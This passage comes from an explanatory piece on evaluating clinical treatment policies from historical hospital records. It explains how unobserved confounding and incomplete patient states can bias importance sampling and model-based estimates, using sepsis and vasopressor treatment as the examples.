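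The ranges widen quickly when there are many decisions. If hidden factors can change the odds by a factor of 1.1 in every block, an 18-block weight could be wrong by a factor of up to 5.6. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) found that even a small amount of confounding at each decision can heavily bias the estimate. The paper obtained useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, and tested them on simulated sepsis and autism treatment. That assumption might be reasonable for a choice made on arrival, before staff have recorded much, but it is less plausible for vasopressors, which doctors adjust at the bedside throughout a stay.

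#### Partly observed states

A state can be incomplete without causing confounding. The hospital database includes the blood pressure readings missing from Yan and colleagues' state, so adding them to the state, or estimating the clinicians' policy from the full record, would fill that gap. A doctor's impression that a patient looks worse isn't in the database, so no choice of features can recover it.

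An incomplete state also affects the evaluation methods differently. If doctors acted only on recorded information, importance sampling remains valid as long as the probabilities of their treatment choices are estimated from the patient's whole recorded history. Fitted evaluation and patient models can still be wrong, because they treat patients with the same state as interchangeable even if their histories lead to different outcomes. If doctors also acted on unrecorded information, all of these methods can be wrong.

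Lee and colleagues used 243 features, chosen with a clinician, to reduce confounding, but acknowledge that some may remain. They see evaluation on old records as a way to decide which policies deserve a prospective study. In a study that assigns treatments at random, a doctor's unrecorded impressions can't influence which treatment a patient receives, so the hospital can measure the policy's cost directly.
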